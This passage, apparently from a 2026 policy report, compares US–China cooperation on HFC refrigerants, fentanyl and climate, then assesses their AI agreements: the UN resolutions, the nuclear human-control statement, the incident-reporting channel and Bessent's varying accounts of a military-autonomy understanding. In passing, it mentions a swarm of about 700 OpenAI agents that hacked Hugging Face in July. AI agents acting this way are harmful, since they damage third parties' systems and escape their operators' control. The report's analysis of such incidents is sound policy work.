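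The United States, Europe and Japan had all begun discussing their own HFC restrictions, so Chinese exporters of air conditioners faced a confusing set of foreign rules and had reason to prefer a single international one. The planning commission also began treating HFCs as part of its domestic climate policy and warned chemical companies that tighter limits were coming.

In June 2013 Obama and Xi agreed to use the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs, while continuing to count the emissions under the UN climate convention (White House, *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down*, 2013). This wording gave two Chinese agencies a role. That September the two presidents agreed to set up a contact group to consider costs, financial help, safety and an amendment to the protocol (second White House release). The head of the UN Environment Programme called the signal from the two countries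 a "confidence builder" (UNEP, 2013).

Hart wrote days after the summit, but the account is detailed and fits what followed. Hart attributes almost none of China's resistance to strategic rivalry. The main obstacle was an industry with expensive new factories, and AI companies with expensive new data centres are in a very similar position.

### What the Kigali Amendment requires

Negotiators finished the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, after seven years of talks. *The Kigali Amendment (2016)*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, sets different HFC limits for developed and developing countries. Each limit is a percentage of a baseline, which combines a country's past HFC use with an allowance for the older refrigerants (HCFCs) that HFCs were replacing.

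| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Average HFC use in 2011–2013, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | Average HFC use in 2020–2022, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline |
| **First limit** | 90% of baseline from 2019 | 100% from 2024 |
| **Later limits** | 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 |
| **Final limit** | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 |

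Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia have until 2028 to freeze their use of HFCs. Every member must license HFC imports and exports and report its production and consumption each year. Members must also destroy, as far as practicable, the HFC-23 that factories create as a by-product. From 2033 they may not trade HFCs with countries that have not joined.

The amendment is binding, but it is not a red line. It leaves each country a permanent allowance because some uses have no good substitute, according to a UNEP fact sheet. Percentages and dates are often easier to negotiate than an absolute ban because they allow many possible compromises.

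China's baseline has a flaw that AI negotiators should avoid. The 2016 agreement based it on output in 2020–2022, so any increase before the end of 2022 would raise China's ceiling for decades. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that HFC production and consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022 and then fell, which it calls a significant achievement. But 2022 was also the last baseline year for most of those countries, and the figures would look the same if producers had inflated their output to earn a higher limit. A treaty that froze AI computing power at some future year's level would reward both countries for building as many data centres as they could before then.

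### Ratification during the break over Taiwan

Xi told the leaders of France and Germany on 16 April 2021 that China would accept the Kigali Amendment, according to IGSD's *China Announces Plans for Domestic Regulatory and Policy Action on HFCs* (2021). Cool Coalition's *China joins Kigali signees* (2021) traces the promise to meetings with American officials on the same day. China deposited its acceptance on 17 June, and the amendment took effect for China on 15 September (United Nations, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2021).

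China, the world's largest producer of HFCs, thus bound itself while the United States was still outside the treaty. This fits the security-dilemma account better than it first appears, because a US law had already reduced China's risk. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, required almost the same cuts as the treaty on almost the same schedule. China could see that the United States would reduce its HFCs whether or not the Senate ever approved the treaty.

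The first Trump administration never sent the Kigali Amendment to the Senate, although Honeywell, Dow, Chemours and Carrier supported ratification (Roll Call, *Trump drags feet on climate treaty and Republicans aren't happy*, 2019). Dialogue Earth argues that the delay removed pressure on China and other countries to ratify, and that China's acceptance then put pressure on India, the second-largest emitter of HFCs.

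The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on HFCs by 69 votes to 27 on 21 September 2022, less than seven weeks after Beijing suspended climate talks over Taiwan. The United States completed its ratification the following month, and China also kept its commitment. The dispute therefore interrupted the talks but did not affect the HFC commitments, the one part of the two countries' climate cooperation that had become law.

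Senators on both sides of the vote cited China. Bill Hagerty, a Republican, opposed the treaty because it gave China "an advantage that they don't deserve" (CNN, *Senate approves treaty to combat climate crisis*, 2022). John Kennedy, also a Republican, supported it, saying that staying out would have restricted American exports and helped adversaries like China (Senator Kennedy's office, *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage*). Another supporter said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record that ratification would "meet our challenge against China".

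Before the final vote, the Senate declared by 96 votes to 0 that China was not a developing country and required the State Department to propose removing it from the treaty's list of such countries. This did not change China's schedule, but it let senators who disliked the unequal terms object to them and still vote for the treaty. Widespread concern about relative gains did not stop the Senate from approving the treaty.

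### Why the treaty succeeded

Manufacturers already had substitutes for HFCs in most uses, such as new synthetic refrigerants, ammonia and carbon dioxide. In 2013 the main producers of replacement chemicals were the American companies DuPont and Honeywell and Japan's Daikin. A limit on HFCs would therefore create a market in which American companies were ahead.

This explains why American business was unusually enthusiastic. AHRI (2023), which represents makers of heating and cooling equipment, credited the AIM Act with 33,000 new manufacturing jobs and $12.5 billion a year of investment, and said the treaty would sustain both. AHRI is an interested party, but many companies told senators the same thing. The US Chamber of Commerce also lobbied for ratification, according to Connecticut Public (2022). HFC limits did not threaten the fossil fuel industry. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment*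 contrasts the ratification vote with the vote on the Inflation Reduction Act, a broader climate law that passed the same year only because the vice-president broke a tie.

Financial aid helped bring in developing countries. Rich members of the Montreal Protocol pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers part of the extra cost of switching away from HFCs. By October 2026 the fund had approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The following month members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, almost half of it left over from earlier years (Ozone Secretariat). The protocol's technical experts had estimated that $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion would be needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the aid may fall short.

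The future trade ban gave countries a reason to join even if they distrusted one another. By January 2022, 130 countries had joined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stratospheric Ozone Treaties and the Kigali Amendment* (2022). An American company shut out of those markets would lose sales whether or not China complied.

The prisoner's dilemma from the security-dilemma section shows how much difference this can make. There, mutual restraint was worth 4, racing alone 5, mutual racing 2 and lone restraint 0, so a government did better by racing even if it trusted its rival to hold back. If other countries impose a penalty of 1.5 on any government that refuses the treaty, racing alone is worth 3.5 and mutual racing 0.5. A government should then comply if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. If the penalty is above 2, it should comply whatever its rival does.

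The trade rule cannot explain the whole American phase-down, because Congress ordered the cuts in the AIM Act almost two years before the Senate accepted the treaty. As Senator Shelley Moore Capito noted in *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022), the act already gave the government all the powers it needed. Industry support seems to have been enough to produce the domestic law, and fear of losing export markets was then a reason to join the treaty as well.

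### Compliance and its limits

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members met their first targets. China says it exceeded its own targets (Xinhua, *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify*, 2026), though its generous baseline made that easier. allAfrica reported that 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment by 18 November 2026.

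The record on HFC-23 is worse. This by-product warms the climate about 14,800 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide, and China reported that its factories had been destroying 99.8% of it since 2018. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, checked such reports against air measurements from a station at Gosan in South Korea, which records gases blowing in from eastern China. They used a model of the winds to estimate emissions from these measurements.

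China reported emitting 1,100 tonnes of the gas nationwide in 2021, but the measurements implied about 4,600 tonnes from eastern China alone. The difference would warm the climate as much as roughly 52 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Adam and colleagues considered other sources of the gas, but these seemed to explain only a small part of the worldwide gap between reported and measured emissions. Emissions from eastern China fell by about 30% between 2018 and 2023. Factories were probably destroying less of the gas than they claimed, although the measurements cannot show which factories or whether officials knew.

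Outsiders had detected a likely violation without sending inspectors. Detection deters cheating only if somebody acts on it, and the response was weak. At their meeting in November 2026, members encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but they could not agree on new monitoring stations in regions the network does not cover.

In May 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency weakened the American commitment by relaxing several deadlines for giving up HFCs in new equipment, though it acknowledged that the AIM Act's requirements still applied until Congress changed them (EPA, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). American refrigeration manufacturers complained that the delay would help their Chinese competitors (Chemnick, *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, 2026). The United States was still a party in October, when *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur,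 Doniger and colleagues, 2026) listed it among the countries that had ratified, although the same president had left the Paris Agreement twice. HFC limits had some protection that climate targets lacked, because they were backed by a statute and by companies that had already invested in compliance.

### Fentanyl as a bargaining chip

Fentanyl kills tens of thousands of Americans a year but very few people in China. China therefore gains little directly from giving Washington the help it wants, and has often asked for something in return.

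Before 2019, Chinese law banned only particular versions of fentanyl, so chemists could alter the molecule slightly to make a legal version. At a dinner in Buenos Aires in December 2018, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in their tariff war, and Xi promised that China would control all fentanyl-like substances as a class. The controls took effect on 1 May 2019.

The control worked as designed, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States nearly stopped. But it did not reduce the overall supply, because Mexican criminal groups took over production, using precursors (the ingredients for making the drug) that they bought largely from Chinese suppliers. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022.

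Beijing suspended cooperation on drugs along with the climate talks in August 2022, but the drug suspension lasted much longer, until Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. The United States lifted the trade restrictions it had imposed on a Chinese police forensic institute over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and the two governments set up a working group. In September 2024 China placed three more fentanyl precursors under control. The UN's drug commission had voted to control all three internationally in March 2022, so even a duty under an existing treaty did not produce prompt action while relations were bad.

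Synthetic opioid deaths fell by about a third in 2024, to roughly 48,000. The average purity of fentanyl powder that American drug agents tested also fell, from about 20% in 2023 to about 11% in 2024. A shortage of precursors would explain both changes, and some researchers think Chinese enforcement contributed. But deaths began falling in mid-2023, before the two governments resumed cooperation. Wider use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and fighting among Mexican cartels may also have contributed. It is plausible but unproven that Chinese controls have reduced supply since 2023.

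Early in 2025 Trump imposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, citing fentanyl. On 30 October he and Xi reached a deal in Busan, South Korea. Trump halved the tariff, and China promised to restrict exports of fentanyl precursors to North America. In November China began requiring licences to ship 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs, which ended the remaining 10% tariff and removed much of his leverage.

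Cooperation apparently survived the ruling. At the Beijing summit in May, the two presidents stressed the need to build on progress in stopping precursors, according to the White House account that Fox News quoted. China's foreign ministry emphasised Taiwan, warning that mishandling it could jeopardise the entire relationship. Another crisis over Taiwan could end the drug cooperation as quickly as the last one did.

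### How the three compare

| | Climate | HFCs | Fentanyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding or not** | Joint statements no; Paris Agreement requires targets and reports but not results | Yes, with fixed limits and dates | Bilateral promises no; UN treaties cover some precursors |
| **Cost in relative power** | Potentially large, because cheap energy supports all industry | Small and mainly commercial | Very small |
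| **Verifiability** | Fair, through fuel statistics and satellites | Good for trade and production, weaker for by-products | Poor, because the chemicals have legal uses and travel in small shipments |
| **Linkage to other disputes** | China suspended talks over Taiwan | None in 2022; the treaty has its own trade penalty | Taiwan, tariffs and the police institute |
| **Durability** | The United States left the Paris Agreement twice | Both countries still members in 2026 | On and off since 2019 |

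The fentanyl agreement is one of the weakest, even though China gives up almost no relative power by policing its chemical exporters. Who benefits from compliance seems to matter more than relative power. Restricting precursors is mostly a favour to the United States, which Beijing can withdraw when it is angry. China owes its HFC cuts to more than 170 other countries, and breaking that promise would hurt its own exporters and its standing in the developing world without doing much damage to Washington.

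Three cases are too few to prove this, and HFCs also had better substitutes and monitoring. Still, the comparison suggests that a bilateral AI deal would be easier to start than a worldwide treaty but more likely to be disrupted by the next crisis over Taiwan.

### What carries over to AI

The Kigali Amendment's main advantage was that it amended a treaty that already worked. Every country had joined the Montreal Protocol and ratified its four earlier amendments, and officials met each year whatever the state of US–China relations. AI has no equivalent treaty. Even with Kigali's head start, 13 years passed between the first North American proposal and the US Senate's approval.

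The United States passed its domestic law before ratifying the treaty, which reassured other governments and made the treaty easy for senators to accept. It has no federal AI law that could do the same. If Congress banned AI systems from posing as human, for example, American diplomats could offer the same rule abroad with almost no further concessions, and Beijing would not have to rely on a promise alone.

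Some of the uses on the Global Call's list have substitutes, but others do not. A chatbot labelled as a machine can do most of what one presented as human can, and an officer can decide whether to launch a missile. A more capable general-purpose model has no comparable substitute. A ban would deprive its developers of the product itself, and no rival group of American companies stands to profit from the ban as Honeywell did from limits on HFCs.

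A trade penalty might transfer better to AI. Countries that joined an AI treaty could refuse to buy models from countries that stayed out, or deny them equipment for making chips. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines and memory that both the American and Chinese AI industries need, so in principle they could penalize either country for staying out. But all three rely on the United States for their security and would find it very hard to penalize Washington, and a penalty that fell only on China would look like another export control.

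The comparison with AI is weakest on monitoring. A laboratory in another country can detect HFC-23 that drifts across the sea, but a dangerous training run releases nothing that identifies it. China's fentanyl laws offer a more practical lesson, which is that it helps to control a whole class of molecules instead of listing them one by one. An AI ban would last longer if it defined the forbidden ability, because a list of particular models would be out of date within months. But testing a model for an ability is much harder than identifying a molecule.

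### The objection that military advantage was never at stake

A sceptic could argue that these agreements are irrelevant to AI because refrigerants and painkillers have little bearing on who wins a war. American HFC policy gives this argument some support. Although the AIM Act's HFC limits were a fairly minor environmental rule, Congress reserved allowances for critical military uses, for fire suppression on aircraft and for the strategically important chip industry, which uses HFCs in etching.

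The evidence from after August 2022 is less clear. Climate talks resumed after three months, while regular high-level military talks did not resume until late 2023, as the sceptic would expect. But cooperation on drugs, which has no military value, was suspended for as long as the military talks. Beijing's choice of what to withhold therefore seems to have depended more on what Washington wanted than on military value.

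The two countries have also accepted binding limits on weapons. Both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for international inspections, in April 1997, and both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. These treaties are only modest evidence against the objection, since neither government relied on such weapons and China was a much weaker competitor in the 1990s. Since the rivalry intensified, the two have not made a binding agreement that deprives either of a major military capability.

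The objection therefore applies well to a limit on frontier AI, but it does not explain why there is no ban on social scoring or on chatbots that pose as human, which have little more military relevance than refrigerants.

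## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had co-sponsored two UN resolutions on AI, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI, and promised to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. American officials said the two presidents had also agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. None of this is binding under international law. Most of it is recorded only in separate summaries from each government, which do not always match.

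### Geneva and the two UN resolutions

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. A Hong Kong newspaper had reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous drones and nuclear command, but they made no such pledge at the meeting. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest.

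Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that China's science ministry, planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry also took part. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing treated the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

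After the meeting, the White House said American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry. It also said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Both governments called the talks constructive, but they announced no agreement, and the Geneva group never met again.

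The UN General Assembly adopted the American resolution by consensus on 21 March 2024, before the Geneva talks, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. It adopted the Chinese resolution on 1 July, after the talks, also by consensus and with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors.

The American resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. It names no such systems, so although this passage resembles a red line, a government can support the resolution and keep using the AI it already has. The Chinese resolution is about helping developing countries build and use AI. It calls for an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Beijing can cite that phrase against chip controls, but Washington can ignore it because both resolutions are only recommendations.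 Neither resolution covers military AI.

Co-sponsorship therefore shows that the two governments could endorse the same wording in the same year despite tense relations. It is much weaker evidence that they agreed on what that wording required.

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese summary of the meeting confirmed the point about nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the summits of late 2026, called the nuclear understanding the only concrete one on AI between the two countries.

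The United States had already made a stronger commitment on its own. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing and executing* a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

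China had moved further than the United States. It had promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in a 2021 position paper it called for weapons that use AI to remain under human control, but it had made no specific promise about AI and nuclear launch. In July 2024, it broke off nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. That September, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a document that used the broader American formula, which covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself. China attended but did not endorse it. Getting Beijing to agree to any sentence about nuclear weapons that November was a diplomatic achievement, and the narrower wording may have made it acceptable.

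The omissions matter because software can shape a decision without making it. Suppose one program scans satellite data and reports 200 incoming missiles, and another recommends a response and ranks the targets. A president with eight minutes to decide approves the top option. This would satisfy the Lima sentence, which requires only that a human make the decision, even though nearly everything the president knew came from software.

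This nearly happened with much simpler technology. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not fully trust the new system. An officer who had watched an AI system give correct answers for years might have trusted it. The Lima sentence does not mention early warning or decision support, or define human control. The two governments also did not arrange any way to check each other's compliance.

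There is little sign that the Lima statement changed American practice. Three weeks earlier, the Biden administration had forbidden its agencies to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. That autumn General Anthony Cotton, who commanded US nuclear forces, said AI would help his staff process information faster but must never make the decisions. In December Congress wrote into its annual defence law that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a nuclear order requires human action. Members of Congress had proposed legislation on the subject in April 2023, so the Lima statement can hardly have prompted the provision.

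China's practice is harder to judge, because Beijing publishes very little about its nuclear command. The Pentagon believes that China is building the sensors and procedures to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before any warheads land. If so, China will rely more on early-warning systems, which the sentence does not cover.

The statement still has some value as a weak restraint, because an American president who wanted to automate nuclear retaliation would now have to break a promise to a rival as well as change a domestic policy. The UN General Assembly has since voted on AI in nuclear command, but without producing a binding rule.

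### How the dialogue came back in May 2026

The Geneva channel did not continue under Trump. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a man who advised Trump's team during the transition recalls telling it to continue the dialogue and finding it uninterested. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he said in May 2026. It changed because both governments were alarmed by the ability of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to find software flaws. Before Trump left for Beijing, American officials were exploring an emergency channel for AI.

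Lizzi C. Lee says in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing at first suspected Mythos was American hype or a pretext for denying technology to China. It then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom networks exposed, which gave it its own reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication. Lee adds that Chinese leaders also see AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so they are likely to seek both guardrails and faster deployment.

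The two presidents met in Beijing in mid-May. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, the first since Geneva. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the presidents discussed such a dialogue but did not formalise it at the time. Both accounts can be true, since leaders can agree to start talks and leave the format, delegates and agenda for later.

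The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), released on 17 May, opens with a promise to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American description of the AI talks, telling CNBC, as Semafor reported, that they would focus on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Such practices would restrict terrorists and criminals but, at least on their face, would require very little of either government.

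In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China would work with the United States to implement the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, but gave no details, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes an interview in which the consultant Paul Triolo predicted, shortly before the first session, that officials would try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

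### A proposed warning system, with chips off the table

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Twelve days earlier, three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). He wanted the two leading AI powers to become more transparent. He did not say how the system would work, and he presented it as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty.

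Greer said that the discussion did not include export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Stanciuc, these controls were the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Leaving them out helped both sides, because a dispute over chips could have taken up the whole meeting. But it also meant that Washington offered China nothing in exchange for its cooperation. Beijing would therefore have reason to accept the proposal only if it valued the warnings themselves or a good atmosphere before Xi's visit.

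Before the summit, Beijing acknowledged that the two countries had discussed AI, but not the proposed warning system. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes consultations on trade and adds a single sentence saying that the two teams also discussed AI. It does not mention the warning system. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, said the talks had been "not bad". Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

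### Two versions of the Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the main talks, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he and China both wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. It was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

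Xi's remark does not directly contradict Trump's claim, because "human control" is vague enough that a government could claim to support it without changing any existing rule. But the Chinese government asked for more than Trump did. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed in the talks that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

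The two governments then published separate lists of results. The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) both quote the American list.

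| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next session** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| **What to call the technology** | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned, and the text says "AI" throughout |

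Beijing confirmed the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words as Washington, but it did not confirm the change of name. The difference is small but may matter, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that far exceed human ability. An official could not tell from either document whether a runaway chatbot was an "SI incident". Stan and Berkowitz both note that it was unclear what kind of event would justify using the channel.

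Over the next few days, the two governments emphasized different results. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Wang's account presented Xi's proposal of 24 September as a joint commitment. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, repeated his objection to international control of AI, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

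The Chinese foreign ministry also said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports this commitment and says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but if an AI system damaged a military network, the two countries would probably use both the AI line and the military one.

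### What happened to the earlier hotlines

Commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which both sides used during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a much less encouraging record.

The US and Chinese presidents gained a direct phone line in 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for a week. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan island, and the US ambassador spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would answer. The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link in 2008. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained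 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it rang for hours in an empty room. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

The problem with crisis hotlines has been China's reluctance and slow decision-making, not the equipment. Chinese officers generally cannot speak for their government until the party leadership has decided its position, which takes time in a crisis. Many Chinese strategists also dislike the purpose of hotlines because they think a reliable one makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, which Beijing would rather discourage.

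The second objection applies less to AI, because Beijing has no obvious interest in making accidents with swarms of runaway agents more frightening, as it might with American patrols. The first objection applies more strongly, since software can spread through a network in the time it takes to convene a meeting.

A simple calculation shows what the channel could achieve and what could go wrong. Suppose China finds American AI agents inside its power grid. Before any call, it thinks there is a 20% chance that they got there by accident and an 80% chance that this is an attack. Suppose also that Washington would report a genuine accident 90% of the time, but that if it were attacking, it would falsely report an accident 45% of the time to delay a response. (All these numbers are invented.) After receiving a call, China should put the chance of an accident at

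0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 33%.

If Washington also had to provide technical evidence that is hard to fake, such as the agents' activity logs, an attacker might get away with a false report only 5% of the time. The same call would then raise the probability that the incident was an accident to 82%. A useful channel therefore requires the two countries to agree on what evidence to share, as well as on a phone line.

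With the better version of the channel, though, silence becomes more alarming. If no call came, China should lower its estimate of the chance of an accident from 20% to about 3%. But Washington might simply not know about the incident, since private companies run most frontier systems. The swarm that hacked Hugging Face in July, for example, consisted of about 700 OpenAI agents. Lim and Kok point out that the notification system has no role for the private sector, and they quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who doubts that the two governments would use it effectively. Unless companies have to report such incidents to their own government quickly, the channel could lead one government to mistake the other's innocent delay for a sign of guilt.

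Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, is more hopeful. He argues that the mechanism requires the two countries only to acknowledge that they are both vulnerable, not to trust each other first. He proposes adding designated contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. These would fix some defects of the earlier phone lines, but they could not force officials to answer a call.

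### Shenzhen and the promise about military AI

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations to control the technology and would not allow them. Undefined guardrails are compatible with that position because they don't specify any rule.

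Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day, but he described the understanding in three different ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The first version is by far the strictest. It would apply to a drone choosing a target or a defensive gun firing at a missile. The third would require only that a human had started the operation. The kind of autonomous weapons that worry campaigners would be illegal under the first version and mostly legal under the third. Bessent was speaking live on television, so it is impossible to tell which version the presidents had in mind, or whether they had distinguished between them.

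Beijing's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as a request and does not say that Trump accepted it. The report does not mention minimum guardrails, military operations, autonomy, the incident channel, or whether the dialogue had held the session planned for that month.

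Until Beijing confirms it, the military understanding is best described as an American report of what two leaders said in private. In September, Beijing had confirmed another AI agreement almost word for word. The omission here does not prove that Bessent invented the understanding, because Chinese summaries are often general and "human control" could include military decisions.

Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he defended the new chip restrictions and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing went ahead with the meeting despite the restrictions. The two governments may have learned to keep safety talks separate from the dispute over chips, as they failed to do with climate talks and Taiwan in 2022. Alternatively, the promises made in Shenzhen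 may have been too small for either side to bother withdrawing.

The presidents expected to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade was likely to dominate, since the planned tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce were still unsettled, as AsiaOne reported. The United States had pared down the G20's agenda and saw the summit largely as a backdrop for the bilateral meeting, according to sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. A binding agreement on AI in Miami therefore looked very unlikely in early December.

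### How the agreements rate

Counting the agreements gives a different picture from examining what each would require. The table below shows what a government would have to give up or reveal to comply with each one.

| | Legal force | Specificity | Cost | Verifiability | Did Beijing confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva talks, May 2024** | None | No commitments | Almost none | Not applicable | Yes, that they took place |
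| **UN resolutions, 2024** | Recommendations | Low | Almost none | Low | Yes, as sponsor and co-sponsor |
| **Nuclear statement, November 2024** | Political commitment | Fairly high, but narrow | Very low for Washington, probably low for Beijing | Almost none | Yes |
| **AI dialogue, 2026** | Political commitment | Fair: a purpose and a month | Low | High, since a meeting either happens or does not | Yes |
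| **Incident channel, September 2026** | Political commitment | Low until the two sides define an incident | Moderate if they use it | Partial, since nobody can count the incidents a government conceals | Yes |
| **"Minimum guardrails", November 2026** | None beyond Trump's remark | None | None | None | No |
| **Military understanding, November 2026** | Oral, as reported by Bessent | Low, with three versions | Low to high, depending on the version | Very low | Not specifically |

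The nuclear promise was the most specific about behaviour, but it required almost nothing new. Only the incident channel could require something uncomfortable of a government, which would have to tell its main rival that an American or Chinese AI system had gone wrong. It is also the only item whose crucial term remained undefined.

### First steps or promises that cost nothing

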